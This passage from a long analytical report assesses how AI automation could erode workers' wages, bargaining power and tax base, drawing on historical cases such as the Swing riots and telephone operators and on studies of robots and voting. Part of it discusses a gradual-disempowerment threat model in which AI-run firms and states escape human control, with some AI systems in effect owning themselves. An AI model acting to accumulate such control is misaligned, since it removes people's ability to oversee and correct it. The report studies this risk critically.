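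Slow diffusion is a good reason to lower the estimate of disruption in the next few years, but a much weaker reason to lower the estimate for the rest of the century. In Korinek and Suh's model, slower automation gives capital time to catch up, but wages still collapse if machines can eventually do every task. People could use the extra time to change who owns the machines or how the state raises its money. Ruling out the collapse requires the stronger claim that some valuable human work will always remain, in supervision or elsewhere. Narayanan and Kapoor believe that it will, but the spread of electricity cannot confirm this because electric motors could not do a supervisor's work.

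### What workers and consumers would lose

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) trace what might follow if human labour lost its value, even without a sudden leap in AI's abilities or any plot by AI systems to take power. They argue that economies and governments have served people tolerably well largely because they could not function without them. People influence these institutions deliberately, by voting or boycotting a company, and also simply by being indispensable. If AI can replace them, they lose the influence that comes from being needed, and their deliberate influence weakens too.

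Workers receive about 60 per cent of American national income, a share that has been fairly stable for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of the economy. Kulveit and colleagues use coffee to explain how the two are connected. Farmers, shippers and baristas supply it because customers can pay, and most customers can pay because they do work that someone else wants. If AI did the work, the money would go to whoever owned the AI. The present shares are well documented, but the forecast that they will fall rests on models like those above. Their graph of collapsing wages is a simplified picture inspired by Korinek and Suh's simulations, so it should not count as separate evidence.

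Workers would lose bargaining power along with income. A strike hurts an employer because the work stops, and Kulveit and colleagues expect unions to lose leverage once AI can keep the work going. Under the task model, this loss may not be steady. While a few tasks still need people, the workers who do them can stop a great deal of machinery. Twenty technicians who keep an otherwise automated port running could close it by walking out, which twenty dockers could not have done when the port employed two thousand. The technicians would keep this power until software could do their jobs or the port trained unemployed dockers to replace them.

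Consumers with less to spend have less influence over what firms produce. In the short run, the problem may be an ordinary slump. As *Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand* explains, a firm that lays off staff saves their wages but ignores the sales other firms lose as a result. If every firm does this, total demand can fall even though each decision was profitable. In the longer run, demand might recover but come from different buyers. Firms would then build more data centres and make less of what people on ordinary incomes want.

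Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people live well on dividends or state benefits but control a shrinking fraction of the economy. In absolute disempowerment, they can no longer afford necessities, because AI-run businesses outbid them for land, energy and raw materials. Korinek and Suh's modelling gives the second outcome a little support. When they add a fixed-supply resource, such as minerals, to their business-as-usual scenario, wages peak after about ten years and labour loses its scarcity after twenty-five, even though some tasks always remain for people.

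One objection is that data centres have human owners. If a thousand families received most of the world's income, inequality would be extreme, but humanity as a whole would not have lost control of the economy. Kulveit and colleagues answer that owners would also face the competitive pressure Bales describes to hand decisions to AI, and that some AI systems might end up in effect owning themselves. Companies already use algorithms for trading and logistics, so this delegation has begun on a small scale, but it is conjecture that it would continue until no human directed the spending.

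### Taxes without taxpayers

Governments, like workers, lose income when wages fall, because they tax wages. In the United States, individual income tax and payroll taxes supplied about 84 per cent of federal revenue in the 2024 fiscal year, according to the Congressional Budget Office. In the United Kingdom, income tax and National Insurance contributions brought in roughly two-fifths of government receipts in 2024–25. Both figures somewhat overstate the tax on labour, since income tax also falls on dividends, rents and pensions. They are also not directly comparable, because the American figure leaves out state and local taxes. Even so, a large fall in labour income would leave either government with a serious revenue shortfall.

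Automation endangers the budget most when it displaces many people and produces little growth. In a hypothetical country, the economy produces 1,000, of which workers receive 600 and owners of capital 400. The government taxes labour income at 35 per cent and capital income at 20 per cent, so it collects 290. If automation then cuts labour income to 300, or 30 per cent of output, without raising output, revenue falls to 245 at a time when many people need help. If output had doubled instead, with workers again receiving 30 per cent of it, revenue would have risen to 490. New tasks for workers would reduce the danger, because they raise total labour income even when their effect on average wages is unclear, as *Automation and Taxation* (2021) notes.

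Voters can raise taxes on capital, which is the simplest reply to the fear that the government will run out of money, and a fairly convincing one. In the example with no growth, raising the tax on capital income from 20 to about 26 per cent would restore revenue to the original 290. Capital can move abroad and its owners can lobby, but an increase of that size is politically plausible, and a majority who had lost wages would have good reason to vote for it.

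Kulveit and colleagues are more worried about what happens when the tax works. Labour supplied 72 per cent of the invented country's revenue before automation and supplies 36 per cent after the tax rise. Its share would approach zero if wages did. A government funded by taxes on wages needs healthy and educated people who are willing to pay. Drawing on the historian Charles Tilly, Kulveit and colleagues believe this need helped ordinary people gain schools and political rights. If AI profits fund the government instead, it can neglect its people with little harm to itself. It may also gain power over them, because they depend on its payments.

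The main evidence for this step comes from rentier states, which live on oil or similar income. Kulveit and colleagues say that such states can become less dependent on their citizens, who take less part in politics when they pay no taxes, and that rulers can use the money to keep the elite and the army loyal. The analogy is reasonable, but it doesn't always hold. Norway was a long-established democracy when it found oil and remains one. Botswana has depended heavily on diamonds for decades, and in 2024 its voters removed the party that had governed since independence. Many oil monarchies were already monarchies before they found oil, so oil revenue cannot fully explain their politics.

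Norway and Botswana show that democracy can survive when a state gets a large income from something other than wages, particularly where democratic institutions came first. That is encouraging for countries whose elections and courts work well now. But both states have always needed their people. Norway still taxes wages and conscripts soldiers, and its oil industry needs engineers. Kulveit and colleagues describe a state that no longer needs its citizens for revenue or anything else. No such state has existed, so the record of resource states is only weak evidence about whether democracy would survive in one.

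### Soldiers, officials and judges

Large populations have usually made states stronger. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that AI could change this, because capable AI agents can do the work of a skilled workforce, and a country's power would then depend on how many advanced chips it had. A government whose power depended on chips would have less reason to worry about the health or goodwill of its people.

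The state might also have less reason to fear its citizens. Even a dictator needs human police and soldiers, who can refuse to fire on a crowd that includes their relatives. Kulveit and colleagues regard this as one of the oldest limits on government. Autonomous weapons would not refuse for such reasons, and AI surveillance might identify the organisers of a protest before it took place. Officials and judges provide a similar limit because they have some discretion in interpreting rules. If AI drafted the laws and decided the cases, citizens might need their own AI system just to find out what the law required.

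Parts of this argument are well established. Governments rely on voluntary compliance, coups succeed or fail according to what soldiers decide, and AI already helps lawyers analyse documents. But no state has automated its army or courts to the point where it could ignore the people in them, and a ruler who tried would have to trust the machines, or the few engineers who controlled them, more than he trusted his generals. Kulveit and colleagues think competition will push states in this direction anyway.

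### When institutions stop correcting one another

Kulveit and colleagues argue that the influence that lets one institution make up for another's failure can also do harm. In a healthy society, the state can redistribute income if markets impoverish people, and the press and voters can punish the state if it misbehaves. But companies can also use their profits to influence the state and the public, as tobacco companies did for decades to shape legislation and attitudes to smoking. An AI industry that received most of a country's income could do the same on a larger scale, and AI-written news and entertainment might make it harder for voters to notice.

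They also argue that a remedy in one area can put more strain on another. Redistribution protects people from the market by making them rely on the state, just as the state needs them less. Regulating AI-made media to protect public debate then gives the government power over what citizens hear. Giving voters more direct control of government would limit that power, but also make policy more sensitive to whatever shapes their opinions. Each remedy assumes that some other institution is still sound. Unlike the accumulative risk described earlier, this one requires no final shock, so people could permanently lose control while the economy grew and elections took place on schedule.

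This part of the argument has the least evidence behind it. Lobbying and state propaganda are real, but they don't show that corrections will fail everywhere at once. Tobacco companies, for example, eventually lost much of their influence to doctors, courts and others. People who can see their wages falling also have a motive to act while employers and armies still need them. But on the wage path in Korinek and Suh's models, their bargaining power may be near its peak when the need to use it is hardest to see.

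Informed people disagree about whether societies would correct the problem in time. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, used language models to extract the reasoning of guests on a popular technology podcast. On AI and employment, they found that optimists and pessimists disagreed mainly about causes and forecasts. For instance, Sam Altman of OpenAI and the investor Ray Dalio both expect AI to eliminate jobs, but they disagree about whether the gains will go to a few people, whether displacement will correct itself without new policies, and how much stability is worth giving up for progress. Evidence could in principle settle the first two disagreements, but much of it would arrive only as the displacement took place.

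The official's estimate depends heavily on how much human work AI would have to replace. Kulveit and colleagues describe how humans could permanently lose control, which counts as a catastrophe, without a superintelligence seizing power. But their argument requires AI that can replace people in nearly every role, from earning taxable income to guarding the government. Such AI would be close to AGI even if it fell short of superintelligence. If progress stopped with machines doing 80 per cent of tasks, employers and treasuries would still need people for the rest. A country might go through a decade of low wages and strained budgets, as in the scenario with a bout of automation, but its citizens would keep much of their current leverage.

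## Historical evidence: machine-breaking and earlier automation scares

Workers displaced by machines have sometimes fought back. Between 1811 and 1816, English textile workers known as Luddites broke into workshops and smashed the machines they blamed for low pay and lost work. The government sent troops, and in 1812 Parliament made machine-breaking punishable by death. Scholars disagree about how much the machines contributed to the unrest. The economic historian Joel Mokyr and two co-authors argued in 2015 that workers' fear of replacement had been "greatly exaggerated" as a cause of both the Luddite attacks and the Swing riots, which broke out in the English countryside in 1830. In the policy brief *Rage against the machines*, Caprettini and Voth (2018) quote this view and reject it for the Swing riots, which they have studied parish by parish.

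### The Swing riots

In the early nineteenth century, many English farm labourers spent the winter threshing, beating the harvested wheat with a flail to loosen the grain from the husks. Threshing provided up to half of a labourer's winter income. Andrew Meikle invented a threshing machine in 1786, but it was expensive and unreliable, and farmers bought it in large numbers only after 1810. A worker using a horse-powered machine could thresh about five times as much as by hand, and one using a water-powered machine ten times as much.

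The Swing riots began in Kent in August 1830. Labourers burned barns and haystacks, and farmers received threatening letters signed by an imaginary avenger, Captain Swing. Rioters attacked 514 threshing machines before the end of the year. In *Rage against the Machines*, Caprettini and Voth (2020) report more than 3,000 incidents in 45 counties by 1832, which they describe as the largest wave of unrest in English history.

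Nobody kept a register of threshing machines, so Caprettini and Voth searched 60 regional newspapers published between 1800 and July 1830 for advertisements that mentioned them. People selling or letting a farm often listed its machinery, and manufacturers named their customers. Caprettini and Voth found 549 advertisements from 466 parishes and added the machines mentioned in official farm surveys. Across 9,674 parishes, riots were about twice as likely in those with at least one recorded machine (26.1 per cent) as in those with none (13.6 per cent), although nearly three-quarters of the parishes with machines had no riot.

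Caprettini and Voth also give winter unemployment as 7.6 per cent where machines had spread and 5.5 per cent elsewhere, based on returns from about 600 parishes in 1834. Their summary table puts average winter unemployment at 12.8 per cent, so these figures are probably the rise in unemployment from summer to winter rather than the full winter rates. Either way, the difference is about two percentage points, and summer unemployment was no higher in parishes with machines. That fits the explanation that the machines took away winter work.

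### Using soil to test for cause and effect

The higher risk of riots might have had another cause, such as a local grievance that happened to coincide with the machines. Caprettini and Voth therefore use heavy, clay-rich soil as an instrumental variable, a factor that affects the outcome only through the supposed cause. Wheat was the only grain that early machines could thresh profitably, and British farmers found it harder to grow on heavy clay, so parishes with more clay had fewer machines. If clay had no other effect on unrest, any difference in riots between parishes with more clay and those with less must have come from the machines.

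After adjusting for population and other characteristics, they found that a parish entirely on heavy soil had 0.034 fewer recorded machines and 0.218 fewer riots than a parish with no heavy soil. Dividing the difference in riots by the difference in machines gives about 6.4 riots per machine. A plain regression, which compares riots in parishes with more and fewer recorded machines, gives about 0.4.

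Caprettini and Voth offer three reasons for the gap. Farmers who expected trouble may have avoided buying machines, so some of the angriest parishes had few. Some unobserved factor may have influenced both machines and riots, which could distort the plain regression in either direction. The records also miss most of the machines. Rioters attacked threshing machines in 320 parishes, but published advertisements mention one in only 36 of them. The plain regression therefore treats many parishes with machines as if they had none, which hides part of the effect.

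Machines missing from the records also inflate the larger estimate, 6.4 riots per machine. If the records include only about one machine in nine, the real difference between clay parishes and the others was about 0.31 machines, and each machine led to about 0.7 riots. This correction is rough, but it suggests that 6.4 is the number of riots per recorded machine, and that installing one more thresher led to far fewer.

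Even so, 6.4 riots per machine is too many. The data contain about 600 recorded machines and 3,000 riots, but at that rate the machines would account for about 3,800 riots. At 0.4 each, they would account for only about 8 per cent of the riots. Chance may explain part of the problem, since the margin of error on the larger estimate runs from about 3 to 9.5. Soil may also have affected unrest in some other way, and dividing by a number as small as 0.034 greatly magnifies any such effect. If clay prevented 0.1 riots per parish for reasons unrelated to machines, the estimate would fall from 6.4 to 3.5. Caprettini and Voth found that clay parishes had similar occupations, population density and poor relief to other parishes, and similar levels of unrest before 1830. The evidence that machines caused riots is therefore fairly convincing, but the number they caused remains very uncertain.

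### What made unrest worse or milder

In many places, landowners had enclosed the common land where labourers used to keep a cow or a few sheep. The association between machines and riots was stronger in districts with more enclosure, where a labourer who lost his winter wages had little else to live on. In the half of parishes closest to a manufacturing centre, the association was only a third as strong as in the other half, presumably because displaced labourers could look for work in town. Caprettini and Voth call these results suggestive because they had to rely on plain regressions.

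Their 2018 brief adds that machines and riots were less closely associated in parishes with more generous poor relief. That would be encouraging for modern welfare states, but the finding is tentative because the 2020 article says there was too little data to take account of discontent with the Poor Laws.

Threshing machines had also been in use for years without causing a revolt on this scale. The riots followed a poor harvest and coincided with news of revolutions in France and Belgium, and each riot made others nearby more likely. Someone who saw the machines spreading through a quiet countryside in 1825 could easily have concluded that labourers had accepted them.

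### Repression and then reform

The government used the army to put down the riots, and a special commission passed 252 death sentences, most of which were later commuted. Whigs and Tories both supported repression but disagreed about whether to reform Parliament. In March 1831 the House of Commons voted 302 to 301 for a Whig bill to extend the right to vote. The prime minister, Earl Grey, then obtained an election that was in effect a referendum on reform.

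Aidt and Franck (2015), in *Democratization Under the Threat of Revolution*, counted the riots within 10 kilometres of each of the 244 English constituencies. They estimate that each riot raised reformers' share of the seats there by 0.47 percentage points. The reformers' average share rose from 42.9 per cent in 1830 to 56.6 per cent in 1831. Aidt and Franck calculate that the riots alone would have raised it to 48.1 per cent. They call this about half of the increase, though by their own figures it is nearer two-fifths. Their other methods give effects two to five times as large.

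They also checked whether riots had broken out in places that already favoured reform. The number of riots near a constituency did not predict its result in the 1830 election, which was held before the main wave of unrest. Riots between 50 and 75 kilometres away had no detectable effect on the 1831 result, which suggests that people were reacting to violence they had seen or heard about from neighbours.

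The House of Lords rejected the bill that autumn. It became law in June 1832, after further riots in the towns and after the king promised to create new lords if necessary. Aidt and Franck estimate that the electorate grew from 2–3 per cent of the English population to 4–6 per cent. The new voters were people with property, and farm labourers, who had rioted, still could not vote.

The Swing riots may therefore have helped to improve an institution, though they were not the only influence. In *What Motivates an Oligarchic Elite to Democratize?*, Aidt and Franck (2019) test the threat of revolution against public opinion and political expedience as explanations for the Commons vote. Aidt, Leon and colleagues report in *The threat of revolution can play a pivotal role in spurring democratisation* that credible threats also led rulers in nineteenth-century Europe and in Africa to reform before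 a revolution could happen. Such threats lead to reform only if rulers fear their people. If Kulveit and colleagues are right that automated police and armies would remove that fear, a future government might repress unrest without conceding anything afterwards.

### Did the riots slow the spread of machines?

If riots delayed new technology in the 1830s, a backlash might also delay dangerous AI. The abstract of *Rage Against the Machines* (Voth and Caprettini, 2017), an early version of the study, says that technology adoption and patenting slowed "for decades" in areas affected by the riots. The 2018 brief similarly says that farmers in those areas avoided other new machines as well as threshers, and that parishes further from the violence had higher patenting rates, a pattern that did not exist before 1830.

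The 2020 article leaves this claim out. Authors often cut results to save space, so the omission may not mean they found a mistake, but the claim lacks the support of the published version. Even if it is correct, it only compares one part of England with another. Where riots put off inventors and farmers in Wiltshire, others in Yorkshire may have taken their place, in which case the country as a whole lost little time. The claim is therefore weak evidence that public anger would slow a technology that companies in several countries are competing to build.

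### The automation scare of the 1960s

In March 1964 a group of activists, professors and technologists, including the chemist Linus Pauling and the economist Gunnar Myrdal, sent President Lyndon Johnson a memorandum called "The Triple Revolution". The three revolutions were automation, nuclear weapons and human rights, but it was mainly about automation. It predicted that machines would provide "almost unlimited productive capacity" while needing fewer and fewer manual workers, so unemployment would keep rising. The group wanted the government to pay for public works, redistribute income and restrain the use of new technology.

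American unemployment instead fell from about 5 per cent in 1964 to about 3.5 per cent in 1969. Tax cuts and Vietnam War spending help explain the fall, so it does not prove that automation creates as many jobs as it destroys. The sociologist Daniel Bell later pointed out that productivity had not jumped spectacularly either, though it should have if machines were taking over most production.

The episode is a good reason to distrust confident forecasts of imminent mass unemployment, including those by eminent people. But because the predicted unemployment never arrived, it offers little evidence about how well a society would cope if such a forecast came true.

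The writer Martin Ford argued in 2015 that the memorandum was early rather than wrong. He cited trends that began in the 1970s and 1980s, including stagnant wages and a decline in labour's share of income. These trends were real, but trade and weaker unions may also have contributed. A prediction with no date is also hard to refute, because its defenders can always say it has not come true yet.

### Telephone operators

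Automating telephone exchanges did eliminate a common job. In 1920 an operator connected each call by plugging wires into a switchboard. Most operators were young women. About 2 per cent of all working women in the United States were operators, as were about 4 per cent of young, white, American-born working women. Up to 40 per cent of operators left each year, so as many as 15 per cent of the women in that group born around 1900 may have done the job at some point.

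Between 1920 and 1940, AT&T installed mechanical switches that let callers dial numbers themselves. It converted exchanges one at a time, and similar cities sometimes switched many years apart. Lawrence, Massachusetts, switched in 1924, and Lowell, ten miles away, switched in 1939. *Answering the Call of Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2024) used these differences in timing to estimate the effects of the change in cities of up to 100,000 people.

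The number of young women working as operators fell by 50 to 80 per cent as soon as a city switched, which eliminated nearly 2 per cent of all young women's jobs there. Yet women who reached working age afterwards were as likely to have a job as they would otherwise have been. More of them became typists, secretaries or food servers, and Feigenbaum and Gross found no evidence that wages fell significantly. Most of the new secretarial jobs were in industries that had not employed secretaries before, which looks like the reinstatement effect in Acemoglu and Restrepo's model. The recovery was weaker in manufacturing cities and in places where the Great Depression had reduced demand.

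The women who already worked as operators did worse. Feigenbaum and Gross traced them through online family trees, because many had changed their names when they married. Ten years later, former operators who were over 25 at the start were about 7 percentage points less likely to be working if their city had switched. Former operators of all ages who still had jobs were in occupations that paid about 5 per cent less than the ones they would otherwise have had. A government that looked only at the employment rate of young women would have missed these losses.

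Feigenbaum and Gross did not study political unrest, but nothing like the Swing riots followed the automation of telephone exchanges. High turnover probably helped, since a company that expects to lose 40 per cent of its staff within a year can cut jobs largely by not replacing people who leave. Operators also had some warning, because preparing an exchange for the change usually took two or three years.

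### How far the comparison with AI holds

A technology that spreads slowly across a country can still cause a revolt, as the threshing machine did more than forty years after its invention. The speed of spread seems to matter less than how much work people lose in one place and whether they can find other work nearby. Switching a city to dialling eliminated operators' jobs there within minutes, but dialling took nearly sixty years to reach the whole Bell telephone network. At any given time, most cities had not recently lost their operators, and Feigenbaum and Gross found that displaced operators were more likely to move away. A company can release an AI system to customers everywhere on the same day. If many firms then reorganised around it at the same time, even slowly, displaced workers would have fewer unaffected places to move to.

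The number of people affected may matter even more. Threshing was the main winter income of farm labourers, the largest group of workers in most English counties, while telephone operators were a small part of the workforce. Feigenbaum and Gross compare the share of women's jobs at stake in 1920 to the share of American workers who are now cashiers or customer service staff. If AI displaced only a group of that size, most local economies could probably absorb the shock again, although many of the displaced workers would not fully recover. The operators' experience would be a poor guide if AI displaced office workers in general.

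The operators' successors also had the advantage that they could become typists, since dial telephones did not replace typing jobs. Future workers may lack such an alternative, because AI that can answer customers' calls can often draft letters too. Korinek and Suh's doubt about new tasks therefore applies to such AI. The record from the 1830s and the 1920s cannot settle that doubt, because the machines of those years each did one job.

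Riots are less likely today for political reasons. Labourers in 1830 had no vote and no union, and they depended on poor relief that varied from parish to parish. Workers in a modern democracy can vote against a government instead of rioting, and research on industrial robots has examined whether they do. Having the vote does not rule out violence, since some people have recently attacked AI targets. Countries without fair elections are more comparable to England in 1830.

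Estimates of the risk of unrest that rely on well-known examples will probably be too high. The Luddites are famous because they smashed machines, while few people have heard of the telephone operators, whose would-be successors became typists instead. Caprettini and Voth partly avoid this bias by including thousands of parishes that stayed quiet, but they chose a period already known for its riots. Estimating how often automation leads to unrest would require listing every large wave of automation, including the forgotten ones, and counting how many ended in violence. Four episodes are far too few for that, and one of them involved less automation than people had feared.

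The official could learn little about catastrophe from even a complete list of past episodes. The British state survived the Swing riots, which is slight reassurance that unrest need not lead to collapse. But threshing machines could not exploit a weakened government, as a superintelligent AI might, and rioters in 1830 had nothing more destructive than fire. The history does give her a reason to expect more unrest where job losses are concentrated and other work is scarce.

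## Statistical studies of industrial robots and voting

Unlike the Swing rioters, factory workers in western Europe and the United States could respond to automation by voting. Their employers installed growing numbers of industrial robots from the early 1990s. Researchers have since tested whether the people and places most exposed to robots voted differently from others. The researchers mostly rely on counts by the International Federation of Robotics, which defines an industrial robot as a reprogrammable machine that works without an operator and can do various tasks, such as welding, packaging or assembly. The counts exclude single-purpose machines, such as textile looms, and all software.

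### How researchers measure exposure

The Federation counts robots by country and industry, not by region, so researchers estimate how many each region received. The usual exposure measure, which Acemoglu and Restrepo developed, starts with a region's mix of jobs before the robots arrived. It multiplies each industry's share of those jobs by the number of robots per worker that the industry added nationally, then adds up the results across industries.

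Suppose a country has two regions. In 1990, 20 per cent of workers in the first region made cars and 10 per cent made food. In the second, 2 per cent made cars and 20 per cent made food. Over two years, the country's car industry adds 5 robots per thousand workers and its food industry adds 0.5. The first region's exposure is 0.2 × 5 + 0.1 × 0.5, or 1.05 robots per thousand workers, and the second's is 0.02 × 5 + 0.2 × 0.5, or 0.2. If a radical-right party then wins 8.7 per cent of the vote in the first region and 7 per cent in the second, a difference of 0.85 robots per thousand workers corresponds to a difference of 1.7 points in vote share, or 2 points for each extra robot per thousand workers.

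The robots may not have caused the difference. Firms buy more robots when business is good, and voters may favor mainstream parties more at such times, which would hide part of any effect. Strong local unions could also influence both robot adoption and votes. Researchers therefore use robot adoption in other countries as an instrumental variable. If foreign car makers added 4 robots per thousand workers and foreign food makers added 1, the same calculation gives an exposure of 0.9 for the car region and 0.28 for the food region. Unions in the car region could hardly have affected what foreign firms bought. With only two regions, using the instrument would not change the estimate of 2 points, but with hundreds it lets researchers exclude differences in exposure that foreign adoption does not predict.

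The instrument fails if something besides robots affected the same industries everywhere. If car makers in every rich country also moved plants abroad, that might have changed votes in car regions, and foreign robot numbers would still appear to explain the change.

Measuring one person's exposure to automation is harder. If a man loses a car-factory job to a robot and becomes a restaurant cleaner, a measure based on his current job would count him as safe, because cleaning is difficult to automate. Anelli, Colantone and Stanig (2019), in *We Were the Robots*, instead use his age, sex, education and region to predict how likely he would have been to work in each occupation in the early 1990s. They weight each likelihood by how easily machines could take over that occupation, add up the results, and multiply the total by the recent growth in his country's stock of robots.

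### Robots and the radical right in western Europe

Anelli and his co-authors first compared districts in 83 elections in 14 countries between 1993 and 2016. Using the instrument, they found that a rise of one standard deviation in a region's exposure (a typical difference between regions) increased the radical-right share of the vote by 1.8 percentage points. This effect is large relative to the average share of 5.7 per cent, but imprecise, with a margin of error from about 0.2 to 3.4 points. A regression without the instrument gives an effect of a little under 1 point.

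The larger estimate looks too high to be the effect of robots alone. Anelli and colleagues appear to measure exposure in robots per thousand workers. If so, one more robot per thousand workers raises the radical-right share by 8.3 points, or very roughly 80 votes per robot. Acemoglu and Restrepo estimated that each robot in an American local labour market reduced employment by about six jobs. Fear of displacement could affect the votes of many more than six people, but perhaps not 80. More likely, the estimate is too high because the study measured exposure over just two years before each election, and regions that gained robots in those years had often been gaining them for a decade. Other troubles in manufacturing regions may also account for some of the effect.

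The comparison of individuals used survey answers from nearly 100,000 voters. A rise of one standard deviation in personal exposure made someone 2.8 percentage points more likely to vote for the radical right when the researchers used experts' assessments of which occupations machines could take over. The figure was 1.3 points when they used workers' answers in a 1997 survey about whether new technology would reduce the number of jobs.

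Because the measure is built from age, sex and education, men with little schooling tend to score high, and they may favour the radical right for reasons unrelated to robots. Anelli and colleagues therefore added controls for occupational class, basic values and attitudes to gay rights, which reduced the estimate based on experts' assessments by about a quarter. Some of these attitudes may result from economic distress, so the controls could remove part of the real effect. The estimate hardly changed when they allowed each region its own political trend. These checks make it more likely that robots had some influence, but they cannot fully separate that influence from everything else that has happened to less educated men since 1990.

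People with higher exposure were also less satisfied with democracy and felt they had less political influence. A rise of one standard deviation in exposure lowered satisfaction by about 0.013 and perceived influence by about 0.54. The two measures may use different scales, so the larger number doesn't indicate a larger effect. Both results are unlikely to be due to chance, but they are better evidence of the effect's direction than of how much it matters.

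The later article, *Individual vulnerability to industrial robot adoption increases support for the radical right* (Anelli, Colantone and Stanig, 2021), covers individuals in 13 countries between 1999 and 2015. Voters at the 75th percentile of exposure to robot adoption were 3.5 percentage points more likely to support the radical right than those at the 25th, according to a summary by Bocconi University, where the three researchers work. Average support was about 5 per cent. In northern France, where exposure was especially unequal, the gap between the most and least exposed voters reached 6.5 points in 2002.

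The 2021 article adds that comparisons between regions miss economic distress and political dissatisfaction that show up in comparisons between individuals. In a region that installs many robots, some people gain and others lose, and these effects partly cancel out in the average. An official who followed only regional statistics could therefore overlook the discontent.

Left-wing parties, which usually promise to compensate workers, did not benefit. In the 2019 paper, a one-standard-deviation rise in personal exposure raised support for right-wing parties opposed to free trade by about 2.3 percentage points. It lowered support for the pro-trade left and the pro-trade right by about 1.4 points each, and had no clear effect on the protectionist left. Anelli and colleagues suggest that voters no longer believed promises of redistribution, especially after the financial crisis, and that weaker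 unions had weakened workers' ties to the left. González-Rostani (2022), in *Automation, Culture, and Vote Choice*, instead finds that hostility towards immigrants and nostalgia for a more secure past link exposure to radical-right voting in 13 European countries.

### Donald Trump's victory in 2016

The boldest claim in this research is that the spread of robots changed the outcome of an American presidential election. *Political machinery* (Frey, Berger and Chen, 2018) compared 3,108 counties by how much better Trump did in 2016 than Mitt Romney, the Republican candidate in 2012. It estimated that if exposure to robots had grown by 95 per cent less between 2011 and 2015, Trump would have lost Michigan, Wisconsin and Pennsylvania, and therefore the election.

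Frey and colleagues estimate that each extra robot per thousand workers gave Trump 1.3 percentage points of the two-party vote. Their instrument combines each area's mix of jobs in 1980 with robot adoption in the United States, so it cannot rule out some other shock to the same American industries. When they used adoption in ten European countries instead and compared counties within the same state, the result was no longer statistically significant. The estimate rose to 6.8 points, with a margin of error of nearly 12 points either way, because European adoption hardly predicted American exposure once they had added all their controls. This more demanding test does not support the claim that robots increased Trump's vote share, though it does not rule out an effect.

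The claim about the presidency also depends on the size of the estimate. In the calculation, Trump would have lost Pennsylvania by 0.01 per cent of the vote. The plain regression with the same controls gives 0.5 points per robot instead of 1.3, and at that rate Trump would have lost only Michigan and still won the presidency with 290 electoral votes. Almost anything that moved a few tens of thousands of votes could be said to have decided such a close election, so the result is weak evidence of how strongly automation affects politics.

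Trump barely mentioned technology in his campaign. He promised to bring back jobs in mining and manufacturing, although Frey and colleagues note that automation had eliminated many of them long before. A 2017 survey they cite found that 58 per cent of Americans wanted limits on how many jobs businesses could give to machines, but people who want such limits can still vote for a candidate who blames foreigners. If they do, the backlash against disruption changes the government without slowing AI.

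### Withdrawal from politics

Some people respond to automation by not voting. In *Engaged Robots, and Disengaged Workers*, González-Rostani (2022) used surveys from 23 European countries between 2002 and 2018 and found that workers more exposed to automation were about 6 percentage points less likely to vote, 7 points less likely to feel close to a party and 2 points less likely to protest. The differences were smaller among people with higher incomes and in places with strong unions. She measured exposure from the characteristics of people's occupations and did not use the robot instrument, so her results are weaker evidence of causation than those of the European voting studies.

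The machine-breaking of the Swing riots suggests that displaced workers become dangerous to the authorities, but the survey findings on protest suggest that many give up on politics. González-Rostani thinks low income and a sense of powerlessness both discourage people from taking part. A government could wrongly assume that these workers are content because they don't protest.

Abstention could also raise the radical right's share of the vote, because when mainstream voters stay at home its share rises even though nobody has changed sides. This can explain only a small part of the European results, however. Suppose turnout falls from 70 to 64 per cent and everyone who drops out would have voted for a mainstream party. A radical-right share of 5.7 per cent then rises to about 6.2 per cent, an increase of about 0.5 points, compared with the 1.8 points that Anelli and colleagues found.

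Brookings' *Does automation increase support for the far right* describes research by Kurer on routine workers in Germany, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. Workers who lost or left routine jobs tended to support left-wing parties and were between 6 and 15 per cent more likely to abstain, while those who kept their routine jobs were more likely to vote for the populist right. This contradicts the idea that people turn to the radical right after losing their jobs. Anelli and colleagues' results are compatible with Kurer's, because they measured exposure to automation rather than job loss. When they used current occupations and left out the unemployed, they still found more radical-right voting among workers at risk.

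If Kurer is right, fear of economic decline matters at least as much as the decline itself, and votes could shift before job losses show up in the statistics. However, in *Downward Mobility and Far-Right Party Support*, Jacobs and Kayser (2025) review earlier studies and find fairly consistent evidence that unemployed people are particularly likely to vote for right-wing populists. They find no consistent relationship between far-right support and either low income or loss of income.

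### Robots compared with Chinese imports

Imports from China displaced many factory workers in the same period, so comparing their effects with those of robots can test whether the cause of a job loss matters politically. In *Structural Shocks and Political Participation in the US*, Chugunova, Keller and Samila (2023) measured exposure to robots and to Chinese imports in the same American local labour markets, using robot adoption and Chinese imports in other countries as instruments. The table shows the effect of a one-standard-deviation rise in each kind of exposure. The figures for votes cover two eight-year periods between 2000 and 2016.

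| Outcome | Robots | Chinese imports |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in manufacturing employment | about −1 point | about −5 points |
| Annual household income per adult | −$571 | −$762 |
| Growth in votes cast for president | −1.0 point | no clear effect |
| Growth in votes cast for the House of Representatives | −1.3 points | +1.8 points (weak evidence) |

Imports did more damage to manufacturing jobs than robots did, and slightly more to incomes, but only robots reduced voting. Chugunova and colleagues estimate that one more robot per thousand workers led to about 13 fewer voters, roughly twice the number of jobs that Acemoglu and Restrepo say it eliminated. They calculate that robots reduced turnout in presidential elections by about a million people over eight years. In their online experiment, people thought layoffs caused by automation were harder to avoid than layoffs caused by imports,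 and harder for the federal government to deal with.

Political parties may have added to this resignation. Areas with more robots received fewer and cheaper political advertisements on television, and those advertisements were more likely to blame unemployment on trade. However, parties may have spent less there because they already expected fewer people to vote.

The two shocks seem to have had more similar effects on how people voted. Colantone, who co-wrote the European studies, told Bocconi University that the losers from globalisation and automation "tend to display similar reactions in terms of voting". He was describing the direction of the effect, not comparing its size. In the American study of 2016, the plain estimate for robots barely changed after controlling for Chinese imports, offshoring and routine work, so it probably did not just reflect the effects of trade.

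Colantone also sees one advantage of automation over import competition. Import competition ruined whole industrial districts, whereas firms that buy robots are usually successful and produce wealth that governments could redistribute. This resembles the earlier budget example in which output doubled, and the wealth helps only if governments tax it and spend the money.

### From robot votes to institutions and AI

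These studies compare regions or people within the same country, so they cannot show how automation affected the country as a whole. If robots made everyone somewhat richer and weakened the radical right everywhere, with smaller effects in car-making regions, the comparison would still find more radical-right voting where there were more robots. An assessor therefore cannot work out how many radical-right votes robots caused by multiplying the estimate by a country's total number of robots.

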